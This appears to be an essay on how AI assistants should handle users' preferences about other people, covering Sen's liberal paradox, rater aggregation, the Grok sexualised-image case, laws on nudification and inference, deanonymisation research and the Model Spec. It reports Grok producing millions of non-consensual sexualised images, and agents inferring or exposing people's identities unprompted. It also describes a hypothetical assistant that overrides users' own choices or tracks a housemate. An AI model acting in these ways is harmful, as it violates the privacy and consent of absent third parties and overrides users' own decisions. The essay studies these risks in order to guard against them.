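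Chang thinks this goes too far, because a theory can contain several principles and say which takes priority. His own theory would put the Pareto principle first and filter preferences only when people disagree. The feuding neighbours who both want a lawsuit would then get one, but a congregation's disapproval would still not count against a man's wish to live with his boyfriend. This has an odd result in large groups. If a thousand people agree, all their intrusive wishes count, but if one of them changes his mind, those of the other 999 stop counting. Chang accepts that his proposals break some conditions that theorists often impose on such rules, but considers those conditions too strict.

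Julian Blau showed in 1975 that milder intrusiveness can be harmless. He called people "meddlesome" if, roughly, they oppose someone else's private choice and care more about that choice than about their own. Prude is meddlesome because his preference about his own reading covers one step in his ranking, from nobody reading to Prude reading, while his objection to Lewd's reading covers two, from the top to the bottom. Lewd's ranking has the same pattern.

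With two people and separate private matters, a circle can form only if both people are meddlesome. Suppose Prude still disapproved of Lewd reading the book but hated reading it himself even more. He would rank nobody reading it first, Lewd second and himself last. The two men would no longer both prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd, so Lewd could have the book. With three people, though, a longer circle can form even if nobody is meddlesome in this sense.

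A designer who relies on Blau's result has to hope that at least one user has some restraint. The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom gives a reason to want more than that hope. It treats people as unfree if others have the power to interfere with them at will, even if those others don't use it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this kind of freedom faces a version of Sen's problem, and that restricting which preferences people have does not easily solve it.

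Other critics narrowed the private sphere instead. The economists Hillinger and Lapham replied to Sen that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of a person's choice when that choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) answered that their liberalism was an "empty box", because it would protect a person's choice to read a book, wear a dress or express an opinion only as long as nobody objected, and the Pareto principle already protects choices that nobody objects to.

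The same worry applies to a more recent theorem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty? (2025)* proves that a liberal condition and a form of the Pareto principle can hold together, but the liberal condition covers only choices that leave everyone else's utility unchanged. Lewd's reading distresses Prude, so the condition would not protect it.

### Letting people trade their rights

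The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights when this benefits everyone. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Gibbard thought it might seem "too paternalistic" to forbid a bargain that everybody wants. Chang quotes Russell Hardin and Brian Barry, who agree. Hardin calls the right to make contracts one of the most important liberal rights, and Barry says liberalism protects a private sphere from unwanted interference but doesn't stop people from trading with it.

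Sen objected that Gibbard's scheme overrides private rights whenever they conflict with a unanimous preference. Chang replies that nobody else's preference overrides Prude's right. Prude has two preferences of his own, and he cares more about keeping the book from Lewd than about not reading it. A liberal who respects his priorities should let him act on them.

Sen also pointed out that the contract would be hard to enforce, since Lewd can't be sure that Prude will read the book once he has it. Chang considers this a practical difficulty that doesn't show the trade would be bad if it could happen. It matters much more to a designer, because an assistant that enforces such contracts has to watch people in private.

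Sen also objects that Lewd might refuse the trade because he believes people should read what they like. Chang answers that the two men then don't both prefer the trade, all things considered, so the Pareto principle doesn't require it. Sen resists this by defining the principle in terms of happiness. Both men might be happier after a trade that one of them would refuse, and in that case the conflict remains.

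Chang seems right that a unanimous gain in happiness has little moral force if one of the people who would gain doesn't want it. He compares Lewd to a woman who would enjoy a book but doesn't read it because of a moral commitment. Her expected enjoyment gives nobody a reason to override her decision. This matters for an AI that infers preferences from behaviour, because it might correctly predict that a swap would make two people happier and carry it out without asking either of them.

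### Weakening the Pareto principle or redefining rights

Sen concluded that society should sometimes refuse to act on a unanimous wish. This preserves Lewd's choice without assuming that people mind their own business. But Sen saw something very central in the idea that a community can't reject preferences all its members hold, so he didn't want to set it aside lightly.

A machine would also need information about motives, as in Sen's torture example. If Prude needed the novel for an exam and Lewd had already read it, they would again agree that Prude should have it, but no liberal would object.

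People can supply some of that information themselves. Chang describes Sen's later "conditional Pareto principle", which takes people's political commitments into account along with their other preferences. Prude might hate the thought of Lewd reading the book but believe that his own distress is no reason to stop Lewd. If Prude doesn't want his distress to count, there is no longer a unanimous case for the swap. Sen suggested in 1970 that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's choices. This is probably true, but an AI has to deal with people's preferences before they have all learned to do that.

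Robert Nozick rejected how Sen set up the problem, arguing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit society's options rather than determine how it ranks them. People exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world, and society can choose only among the possibilities that remain. Once Lewd has picked up his book, the group can no longer decide whether Prude should be reading it instead.

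Suzumura traces several later accounts of rights, including one of his own, to Nozick's remarks. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's definition often clashes with our ordinary idea of a right. They describe rights with a "game form", which lists what each person may do and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences.

Two colleagues choosing between blue and white shirts illustrate the difference. One wants their shirts to match, and the other wants them to differ. Whatever they wear, one of them would rather have worn the other colour, so by Sen's definition the group can't respect both people's rights. But both chose their own shirts without interference, so it would be strange to say that either had lost a right.

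If Prude and Lewd are each free to do as they please, Lewd still reads the book, though both would rather Prude read it. In *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) work out when such rights conflict with the Pareto principle. Nozick's approach therefore settles who may decide, but does not guarantee that unanimous wishes will prevail.

### An assistant for two housemates

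Ruth and Sam share a flat, a car and an assistant that sets their alarms. Ruth goes to church on Sundays. Sam left the same church years ago and likes to sleep late. Ruth fears for his soul and would stay at home if that got him to a service. Sam thinks the church makes her miserable and would sit through a service if that kept her away.

| Rank | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both go | Neither goes |
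| Next | Only Sam goes | Only Sam goes |
| Next | Only Ruth goes | Only Ruth goes |
| Worst | Neither goes | Both go |

If they decide separately, Ruth, who is a believer, goes to church and Sam, who is not, sleeps in. But both would prefer that only Sam went, so an assistant that honours every unanimous preference would wake Sam for church and let Ruth sleep in.

A designer could turn each way out into an instruction:

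| Way out | Instruction to the assistant | What happens on Sunday | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore intrusive preferences | Ask each housemate only about their own Sunday | Ruth goes | It ignores a swap that both want |
| Use Blau's test | Honour shared wishes if at least one housemate cares more about their own Sunday than about the other's | Both fail the test | The assistant needs another rule |
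| Protect only choices that affect nobody else | Let a housemate decide alone only if the other doesn't mind | Only Sam goes | Neither has any real protection |
| Allow trades | Make the swap if both explicitly agree to it | Only Sam goes, if they agree | One may give in to pressure, and either may cheat |
| Weaken the Pareto principle | Refuse a shared wish that rests on intrusive preferences | Ruth goes | It overrides an agreement between adults and has to judge their motives |
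| Use the conditional principle | Ask whether they want their wishes about each other to count | Ruth goes, if either says no | It fails if both say yes |
| Treat rights as freedom to act | Let each housemate control their own alarm | Probably only Ruth goes | Both may prefer another outcome |

The safest starting point is to give each of them control of their own alarm. The assistant then doesn't have to find out what Ruth thinks of Sam's soul or decide whether her concern is intrusive. It can still help them bargain if they ask, but it shouldn't change the alarms overnight because it has inferred from their behaviour that both would welcome the swap.

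If they do agree to swap, either of them should be able to cancel, which makes the bargain fragile. Once Ruth has decided to stay at home, Sam would rather stay in bed too, and Ruth may suspect this. The assistant could enforce the bargain by tracking Sam's phone to the church and reporting back, but then it would be monitoring his religious attendance for his housemate. That seems worse than losing an occasional bargain.

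Consent also means less if Sam can't easily refuse, so Gibbard's solution works best between people who can both turn down a deal. If Ruth owns the flat and Sam is behind on his rent, his agreement to go to church may reflect the debt more than his preferences.

### Whether a rating is a private choice

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to training on human ratings. He concluded that no democratic method of training can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, and therefore that no model can be aligned with all its users.

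In his example, two raters rank three statements about a political party. Rater A thinks the party is fascist but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias. Rater B is happy to say openly that it is not.

| Rank | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Best | "It's complicated" | "Not fascist" |
| Middle | "Fascist" | "It's complicated" |
| Worst | "Not fascist" | "Fascist" |

Mishra lets B decide between "fascist" and "it's complicated", and between "not fascist" and "it's complicated". The resulting ranking puts "not fascist" first, "it's complicated" second and "fascist" last. There is no contradiction, because both raters agree only that "it's complicated" is better than "fascist", and the ranking keeps that order. Sen's theorem also needs two people with rights, and only B has any.

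A different assignment does produce a circle. If A decides between "fascist" and "not fascist", and B decides between "not fascist" and "it's complicated", then:

fascist > not fascist > it's complicated > fascist

The last step follows from unanimity. But it is hard to see why one of these decisions should be A's private business and the other B's.

The repaired example therefore still doesn't show that the theorem applies to ratings. Painting your walls pink doesn't change the color of mine, but when a developer trains a model to call a party fascist, everybody who asks about the party may read that answer, including the other rater. A rater may keep their opinion to themselves, but what the model tells millions of people isn't any one person's private matter.

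Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to check this by asking why a developer should listen to raters. Raters may be applying the developer's own standards to new cases, in which case the developer can overrule them when they get it wrong. They may be providing evidence, for example about whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive, in which case their ratings matter only as far as they are reliable. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves. Coyne thinks a representative group could have such authority if the developer agreed to it, but that an individual rater doesn't have it just by being a rater. None of these roles gives an individual rater the kind of private sphere Sen had in mind.

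Mishra's better example is a student who doesn't want to see language she considers racist. What appears in her own conversations is much closer to a private matter like the colour of her walls. But this gives her a claim as a user, whether or not she has ever rated anything.

Users may need protection from raters. Suppose a gay teenager asks a chatbot how to tell a friend that he likes him, and every rater prefers an answer urging him to date girls. Their agreement isn't unanimity in Sen's sense, because the teenager isn't among them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from the preferences a training method collects, and warn that adding up the latter may not measure anyone's welfare. Raters asked which answer they prefer can easily give their views on how the teenager should live.

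Formal research on ratings since 2024 has given more attention to an impossibility result by the economist Kenneth Arrow than to Sen's. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of conditions, including the Pareto principle and the absence of a dictator. *Representative Social Choice (2024)* extends his theorem to a setting designed for AI alignment. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They treat unanimity as a minimum standard, but none of the conditions they examine reserves a decision for one person.

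Their survey also shows that reward models can fail even this minimum. If a model could give every answer its own score, the usual training method would always give the higher score to an answer that all raters preferred. Real reward models score all answers with one shared set of parameters, and researchers have proved that such a model can get a unanimous comparison backwards. For example, a crude reward model might judge answers only by length. Every rater prefers a 100-word answer to a 110-word one, and prefers both to a blank page. The model learns from the comparisons with the blank page that longer is better, so it scores the 110-word answer highest. This error overrides a unanimous preference without protecting anyone's private choice.

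A developer who wanted to protect private choices would have to add that protection separately. For the teenager, this could be a rule that lets ratings affect how clear and kind the advice is, but not whom it encourages him to love. Sen's theorem implies that such a rule may override an answer that everyone, including the user, prefers. That should be rare if the user can ask for a different answer.

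Mishra's solution is to build separate models for particular groups or purposes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences (2026)* goes further, arguing for learning each person's preferences individually. It cites Arrow's theorem as motivation but acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to training on ratings. Personalisation would let the student avoid language she finds racist without changing anyone else's answers. Halpern and colleagues warn that a model fitted to one person may narrow what they read and reinforce what they already think.

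Personalisation helps the housemates less. If Ruth has her own assistant, it no longer has to find a Sunday plan that suits both her and Sam, so Sen's theorem has no group decision to apply to. But Ruth still wants Sam in church, and her assistant now follows only her preferences.

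## Requests to expose, track or sexualise other people

Ruth could ask her new assistant to read Sam's posts and judge whether he has lost his faith for good. Sam isn't part of that conversation, so he can't object, correct a wrong guess or rate the answer, and he may never find out that she asked. In the winter of 2025–26, users of one chatbot obtained millions of sexualised pictures, mostly of women, and the people in them often had no say either.

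### Grok's sexualised images

On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, Elon Musk's social network X offered users a feature for altering photos of real people. It ran on Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Requests took only a few words, and an AFP report on SpaceDaily gives typical ones as telling Grok to put a woman in a bikini or remove her clothes. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) describe large numbers of such requests about women and children, including requests to pose them sexually, in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted the results publicly, so a woman's colleagues and family could see them too.

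Conger and her colleagues at the *New York Times* estimated that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the period as nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate for 11 days that also included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had generated, and an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised:

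12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 65%

65% of 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports a rate of about 190 sexualised images a minute. The total includes an estimated 23,000 images of children, or one every 41 seconds. The figure for children is half of one per cent of all the images, so it rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low, but even the low end is more than 18,000. Neither estimate shows how many of the adults had agreed to the pictures.

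A filter for malice would probably have missed many of these requests, since someone can want such a picture as a joke or for pleasure. But a developer can refuse them without knowing the user's motive, because no ordinary motive makes it acceptable to undress someone in a picture without their consent.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, attributes the failure to weak safeguards. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X had filed three annual reports under the Act without assessing Grok in any of them, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

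X at first held users responsible. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users, who could still use it to undress strangers. It added technical limits on editing pictures of real people on 14 January, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a further investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

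Several countries banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) published an update in October. The European Commission was also investigating X, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome in early December. She argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law against sexual images of children, which are plainly illegal, it has little hope with more contested content.

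### What laws on intimate images cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the EU's AI Act, bans "nudification" systems from 2 December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the final articles. The ban covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. It does not apply if the person has freely and explicitly consented to that particular material. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

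A company may not put such a system on the EU market in either of two cases:

- The system is intended to produce this material.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second case is the relevant one for a general chatbot like Grok. The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards should match the state of the art and remain effective against foreseeable attempts to get round them.

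According to the preamble, the ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, accidental results, or partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. A bikini picture of the kind many Grok users asked for can therefore be legal under this ban, however much it humiliates the woman. It is illegal if it exposes any of the intimate parts listed in the preamble, which include the buttocks.

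Private users are largely exempt from the ban as well. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows that the AI Act places no obligations on individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, and that the final amendments leave this exemption unchanged. Someone who makes a nude picture of an ex-partner at home may still break national criminal law. The courts may have to decide whether posting the picture publicly on X still counts as purely personal activity.

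The American Take It Down Act of 2025 applies later, when somebody publishes an image. Under certain conditions, it criminalises knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, or threatening to. It covers real photos and AI forgeries that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain now has the same deadline and that EU law sets none.

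| Case | EU ban | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers an app for undressing people in photos | Banned | Not covered |
| A general chatbot readily makes nudes of real people and lacks adequate safeguards | Banned | Not covered |
| Someone posts a realistic nude of an adult who hasn't agreed | The ban sets no deadline for removing it | Usually a crime, and the platform must remove it on request |
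| Someone makes a realistic nude and shows nobody | No obligation on a private user, though the developer may be liable | Not covered |
| Someone posts a bikini picture that shows no intimate parts | Not covered | Not covered |

A rule on publication can't help a woman who doesn't know the picture exists, and 48 hours is long enough for many people to copy it. Regulating the tools can prevent the picture from being made, but only if regulators can enforce the rules against them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* sets out fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep these apps off their services, and is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

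On the day the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one that went offline was subject to Estonian law. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but offshore sites may stay beyond its reach for much longer. Shultz and colleagues want to impose duties on the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that such sites depend on.

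Their own audit searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women, though not all 50 appear in a fake nude. The search found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. For 22 members, it found pages that put a link to a nudification app next to a biography or portrait, inviting visitors to make the image themselves.

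Critics disagree about whether the ban is well designed. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) accepts that the harms are real but calls the new bans rushed, and points out that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026) proposed requiring systems to request consent before depicting a real person. Under the final text, only systems intended to make intimate material are expected to have a way of collecting consent. A broader rule would have covered the bikini pictures, but a rule for every kind of picture would also cover a birthday card with a friend's face or a cartoon of a prime minister.

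### Whether the law covers guesses about religion or sexuality

The parent who wants an assistant to judge whether a son is gay isn't asking for a picture, so neither of these laws applies. Since February 2025, the AI Act has separately banned systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. The ban doesn't cover the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or some uses in law enforcement.

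This ban doesn't cover inferences from what people write, because the words themselves aren't biometric data, though the rhythm of someone's typing can be. A company would break the ban by offering to pick out gay men from photos of their faces, but not by offering to do so from their posts. The European Commission has published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, but they aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the prohibitions mean.

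The exemption for personal activity also covers the parent, so the ban would place no obligation on them even if they uploaded a photo. The EU's data protection law restricts the processing of data that reveals someone's religion or sexual orientation, and this includes text as well as faces. It also exempts purely personal activity, but that exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the assistant. It is less clear what the company must do when a user pastes in another person's posts. In practice, the son's protection depends mainly on how the developer has built the assistant.

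### What models can work out from ordinary writing

Language models have been good at inferring personal details from people's writing for years. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, income, place of birth and relationship status. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85 per cent right with its first guess and about 95 per cent with three. It could use clues that people don't think of as personal. For example, a commuter who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" is probably in Melbourne, where drivers make some right turns from the left-hand lane.

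Later systems automatically collect such clues from a person's whole account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes one called AutoProfiler, in which four cooperating AI agents extract sensitive traits from the activity of pseudonymous users. Its developers reported accuracy of 85 to 92 per cent. Removing names and other obvious identifiers gives only limited protection, because the remaining details can still reveal the traits.

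Agents that can search the web go further and identify the person. The same paper describes an experiment in which ordinary AI tools identified people who had taken part in anonymous interviews. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on data from the Netflix Prize, a competition for which Netflix had published film ratings without the viewers' names. When given the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2 per cent of the people, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method.

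Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes linked records to a particular person without being asked, although they did so more often on request. So it isn't enough to train an assistant to refuse requests to identify people. Suppose a student asks for a summary of anonymous interviews with people who have left a strict religious community. A helpful agent might look up background information and identify one of them. This would expose that person even though the student had no intrusive preference. Ko and colleagues therefore recommend testing which identities an agent can infer, as well as which data it reads or reveals.

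None of these figures shows how often an assistant would be right about the son. Staab and colleagues didn't test for religion or sexual orientation, and an average over several traits is a poor guide to any one of them. Even a high accuracy can mislead when a trait is uncommon. Suppose the parents of 1,000 sons ask an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time about gay and straight men alike:

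| | 50 of the sons are gay | 300 of the sons are gay |
|---|---|---|
| Gay sons it labels gay | 45 | 270 |
| Straight sons it labels gay | 95 | 70 |
| Share of "gay" answers that are right | 32% | 79% |

The second column may be more realistic, because parents who ask probably suspect something already. A more accurate model would not solve the problem, because although it would put fewer straight sons under suspicion, it would expose more gay sons to parents they had chosen not to tell.

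### Why a worried relative can look like a stalker

Some requests about absent people are much harder to judge than those for fake nudes. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find her sister's new address, and says that the sister moved away in the spring, hasn't answered a message for three weeks and has a history of depression. Most people who send such a message are probably frightened for someone they love. But a violent ex-partner could write the same message, so the assistant can't tell from the words alone which of them it is talking to.

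Follow-up questions help only a little, because a dishonest user can give whatever answers an honest one would. Proof of identity wouldn't show that the request is safe either. A user trying to find her sister may be telling the truth about the relationship, but the sister may have moved to get away from her family. A person can be both sincerely worried and dangerous, as a controlling parent or partner often is.

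Sometimes the conversation contains evidence of the user's intentions. A user may mention that the sister has blocked him, or may have spent the past hour describing how she betrayed him. An assistant should take this into account, but it can't treat a calm and polite message as proof of good intentions.

It can instead compare what each response would do across everybody who might send the message. Suppose 1,000 people send it, of whom 980 are worried relatives and 20 are dangerous. Finding the address is worth 1 to each relative, and each dangerous user who gets it does harm of 100:

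980 × 1 − 20 × 100 = −1,020

Although 98 per cent of the users mean well, finding the address does more harm than good. The assistant could instead draft a message for a mutual friend to pass on, or explain how to ask the police to check on the sister. The police can often confirm that an adult is safe without revealing where she lives. If this help is worth 0.7 to each relative and nothing to the other users, its total value is 686.

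The result can reverse when the possible harm is less severe. If the user wanted a former colleague's work email, a bad actor might do harm of only 10, so giving out the address would be worth 980 − 200 = 780, which is better than 686. These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones, but the comparison doesn't require the assistant to guess what any particular user is like.

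When a user asks for a sister's address, the assistant can offer to help get a message to her instead. This gives a relative who wants to know that her sister is alive most of what she needs, but it is of little use to a stalker, who wants the address and whose message the sister can ignore. If the sister seems to be in immediate danger, the assistant should send the user to the emergency services, who can look for her and are accountable for how they use her address.

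### Judging a request by the person it concerns

Because the assistant knows so little about the user's motives, it does better to consider whether the person the request is about would probably agree to it, how badly complying could hurt her, and whether she has already made the information public.

An assistant can often judge with some confidence whether someone would consent to a request about them. Hardly anybody would agree to let a stranger make a nude picture of them, and most people would be glad for a friend to get help choosing them a birthday present. But consent to one thing isn't consent to another, which is why AlgorithmWatch wanted the law to define consent as specific to its context. The son may have told all his friends that he is gay and still not want his parents to know. A woman who posts a holiday photo of herself in a swimsuit has agreed to let people see it, but not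 to let them alter it.

The likely consent of the person concerned can't be the only test, because an assistant should help with some requests that the person would refuse. A tenant may want to check whether a landlord has kept other people's deposits, and a journalist may want to trace a politician's undeclared income. The assistant should help even though the landlord and the politician would object, because the information concerns how they treat other people or use public power. That reason usually doesn't apply to requests about their religion or love lives.

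The question about public information is the easiest to get wrong, because an agent can work out a secret from facts that are each public, as experiments by Ko and colleagues show. The son's posts, the names of the bars he goes to and the accounts he follows may all be public, but he hasn't published the conclusion someone could draw from them. The assistant should ask whether the person has made the answer itself public. Even then, giving it can be dangerous. The sister's address may be in an official register, but an assistant that finds it there makes a stalker who hadn't thought to look more dangerous.

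| Request | Would the person agree? | Possible harm | Is the answer public? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a realistic nude of a colleague | Almost certainly not | Severe and lasting | No | Refuse |
| Judge from a son's posts whether he is gay | He hasn't told his parents | He could lose his home or family | No, only hints | Decline to guess, and help the parent talk to him |
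| Find the new address of a sister who has stopped replying | Doubtful | Possible violence | Perhaps, in scattered records | Help the user to send a message or ask for a welfare check |
| Say which church a senator attends, when she often speaks about it | Yes | Low | Yes, from her own speeches | Answer |

The parent may be disappointed, and may have asked only to be kinder to their son. The assistant can still help by suggesting ways to show him that he would be welcome whatever he had to tell them, which leaves him to decide whether to tell them anything.

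To keep the son's secret, the assistant also has to give the same reply whatever the posts contain, and give that reply to every other parent who asks about a son. If it refused only when the posts suggested that the son was gay, and otherwise reassured the parent that he seemed to be straight, the parent could infer from a refusal what the posts suggested.

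## Rules that limit what a user may ask of an assistant

Developers of deployed assistants mostly handle harmful preferences by leaving them as they are and limiting what the system will do to satisfy them. For example, when a parent asks an assistant to guess something about their son and it declines, the parent still wants to know. The assistant won't act on that wish, but it doesn't correct it or give it less weight when adding up preferences, and it still helps the parent with recipes and tax returns.

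A limit on what users may ask is easier to apply than a preference filter because it can be based on what the assistant does, regardless of why the user wants it. The developer still has to decide where to set the limits, and researchers have proposed at least three grounds for doing so.

### Harm, roles and bounds

Mill's harm principle rules out helping a man humiliate his ex-partner but seems to leave a gambler free to bet. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society must tolerate gambling, but he was much less sure whether it should tolerate the keeper of a gambling house, who has an interest in encouraging it. An assistant that finds the gambler a betting site at midnight is more like the keeper than the gambler, especially if its developer earns more the longer he uses it.

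Mill's principle also limits only interference, so it gives a gambler no right to an assistant's help. If the assistant declines to find him a betting site, he can search for one himself in seconds. But if the assistant handles all his payments, declining to help comes close to stopping him.

The parent's request is harder to settle by looking for harm. The assistant's guess about the son does him no immediate physical or financial damage, though it could later if the parent throws him out. To protect him reliably, a developer has to count losing control of his secret as a harm. That seems right, but it depends on a view about privacy that isn't part of the harm principle.

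Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) take a broader approach in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They argue that an assistant must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that come from fair deliberation and include laws, norms and ethical standards. A third party's claim not to be harmed is then one of several the assistant must consider. The assistant can also go wrong by serving a developer who profits when the gambler plays for longer, or by restricting a user who is harming nobody.

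Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base the limits on the assistant's role. A librarian will find a reader a book about poisons without asking why, but won't tell him what someone else has borrowed. Most library users understand both norms, and neither depends on how strongly the reader wants the information. A system with a narrow job can follow the norms of that job. For a general-purpose system, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, with standards that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on.

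This changes what developers should ask raters. Someone may laugh at a cruel message to an ex-partner and still think a good assistant wouldn't write it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current training treats such judgements about a norm as if they were what people prefer all things considered.

Roles can be harmful, though. Casinos employ hosts to keep heavy losers at the tables, and a chatbot that performed this role perfectly would harm gamblers. The requirement of agreement excludes the role, since gamblers' families would presumably object. General-purpose assistants are also so new that nobody has settled what a good one should do when a worried parent asks about a son.

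The third approach, "personalisation within bounds", comes from Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) summarises it as letting people adapt a model to their liking as long as it doesn't break certain community values or rules. In the three tiers that Kirk and colleagues describe, governments set restrictions that nobody can remove, organisations that provide the model add their own, and users adjust the model within those limits.

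The tiers determine who may change a rule, but not which rules belong in which tier. One sensible test is who suffers if someone switches the rule off. The gambler can reasonably control a reminder about his rent because he bears most of the loss. But a rule that protects the ex-partner would be useless if the man who wants to hurt her could turn it off.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a similar structure. OpenAI first published it in May 2024 and reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

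Each rule has one of five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a "root" rule. Only OpenAI can change a "system" rule, for example to suit a user's age. Developers who build on the model can change "developer" rules, and users can switch off "user" rules by saying so. Context alone can override a "guideline". For example, a request to talk like a pirate implies that swearing is fine. OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as possible at this lowest level to avoid paternalism.

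An example in the 2026 edition closely resembles the gambler's case. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model would violate the Spec by placing the order, which ignores the earlier request, or by flatly refusing, which gives that request too much weight. It should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

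This is meant to guard against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this warning and OpenAI's alternative. Under that alternative, the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made.

Under this rule, when the gambler who said on Monday that he wanted to stop asks for a betting site on Friday night, the assistant would question the request, then comply if he insisted. This is a much weaker safeguard than the seven-day delay he might have set for himself. It works if a moment's pause is enough to make him reconsider, but not if he is already sure that tonight is an exception.

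The Spec is stricter about danger to life. The previous year's edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), made it a root rule not to encourage or enable self-harm. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the possible suicide risk and offer sources of help instead of naming a hardware shop. In another, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The model should suggest rest and a talk with someone they trust, and shouldn't look up flights. So a model might be justified in holding back from helping a gambler spend money if he showed signs of mania, but not just because he will probably regret it.

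When a request involved harm to others, the 2025 edition told the model to refuse any user who revealed an illicit purpose, even if it would give anyone else the same information. The model could calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a curious user, but not for one who said he was buying explosives to fill it. If the purpose was unclear and no other rule forbade helping, the model was supposed to assume good intentions. It was never allowed to question users about their purpose to decide whether to refuse.

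That leaves a gap around cruelty that breaks no law. The 2025 rule against abuse and harassment was only a user-level default, so a user could ask the model to make fun of his own baldness. A plan to humiliate an ex-partner would conflict with root rules if it used threats, private information or insults about her religion, but it might not if it involved only a devastating, truthful speech at her office party. The Spec's one relevant example is in the 2025 edition, which forbade a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities, but that letter was meant to change his vote.

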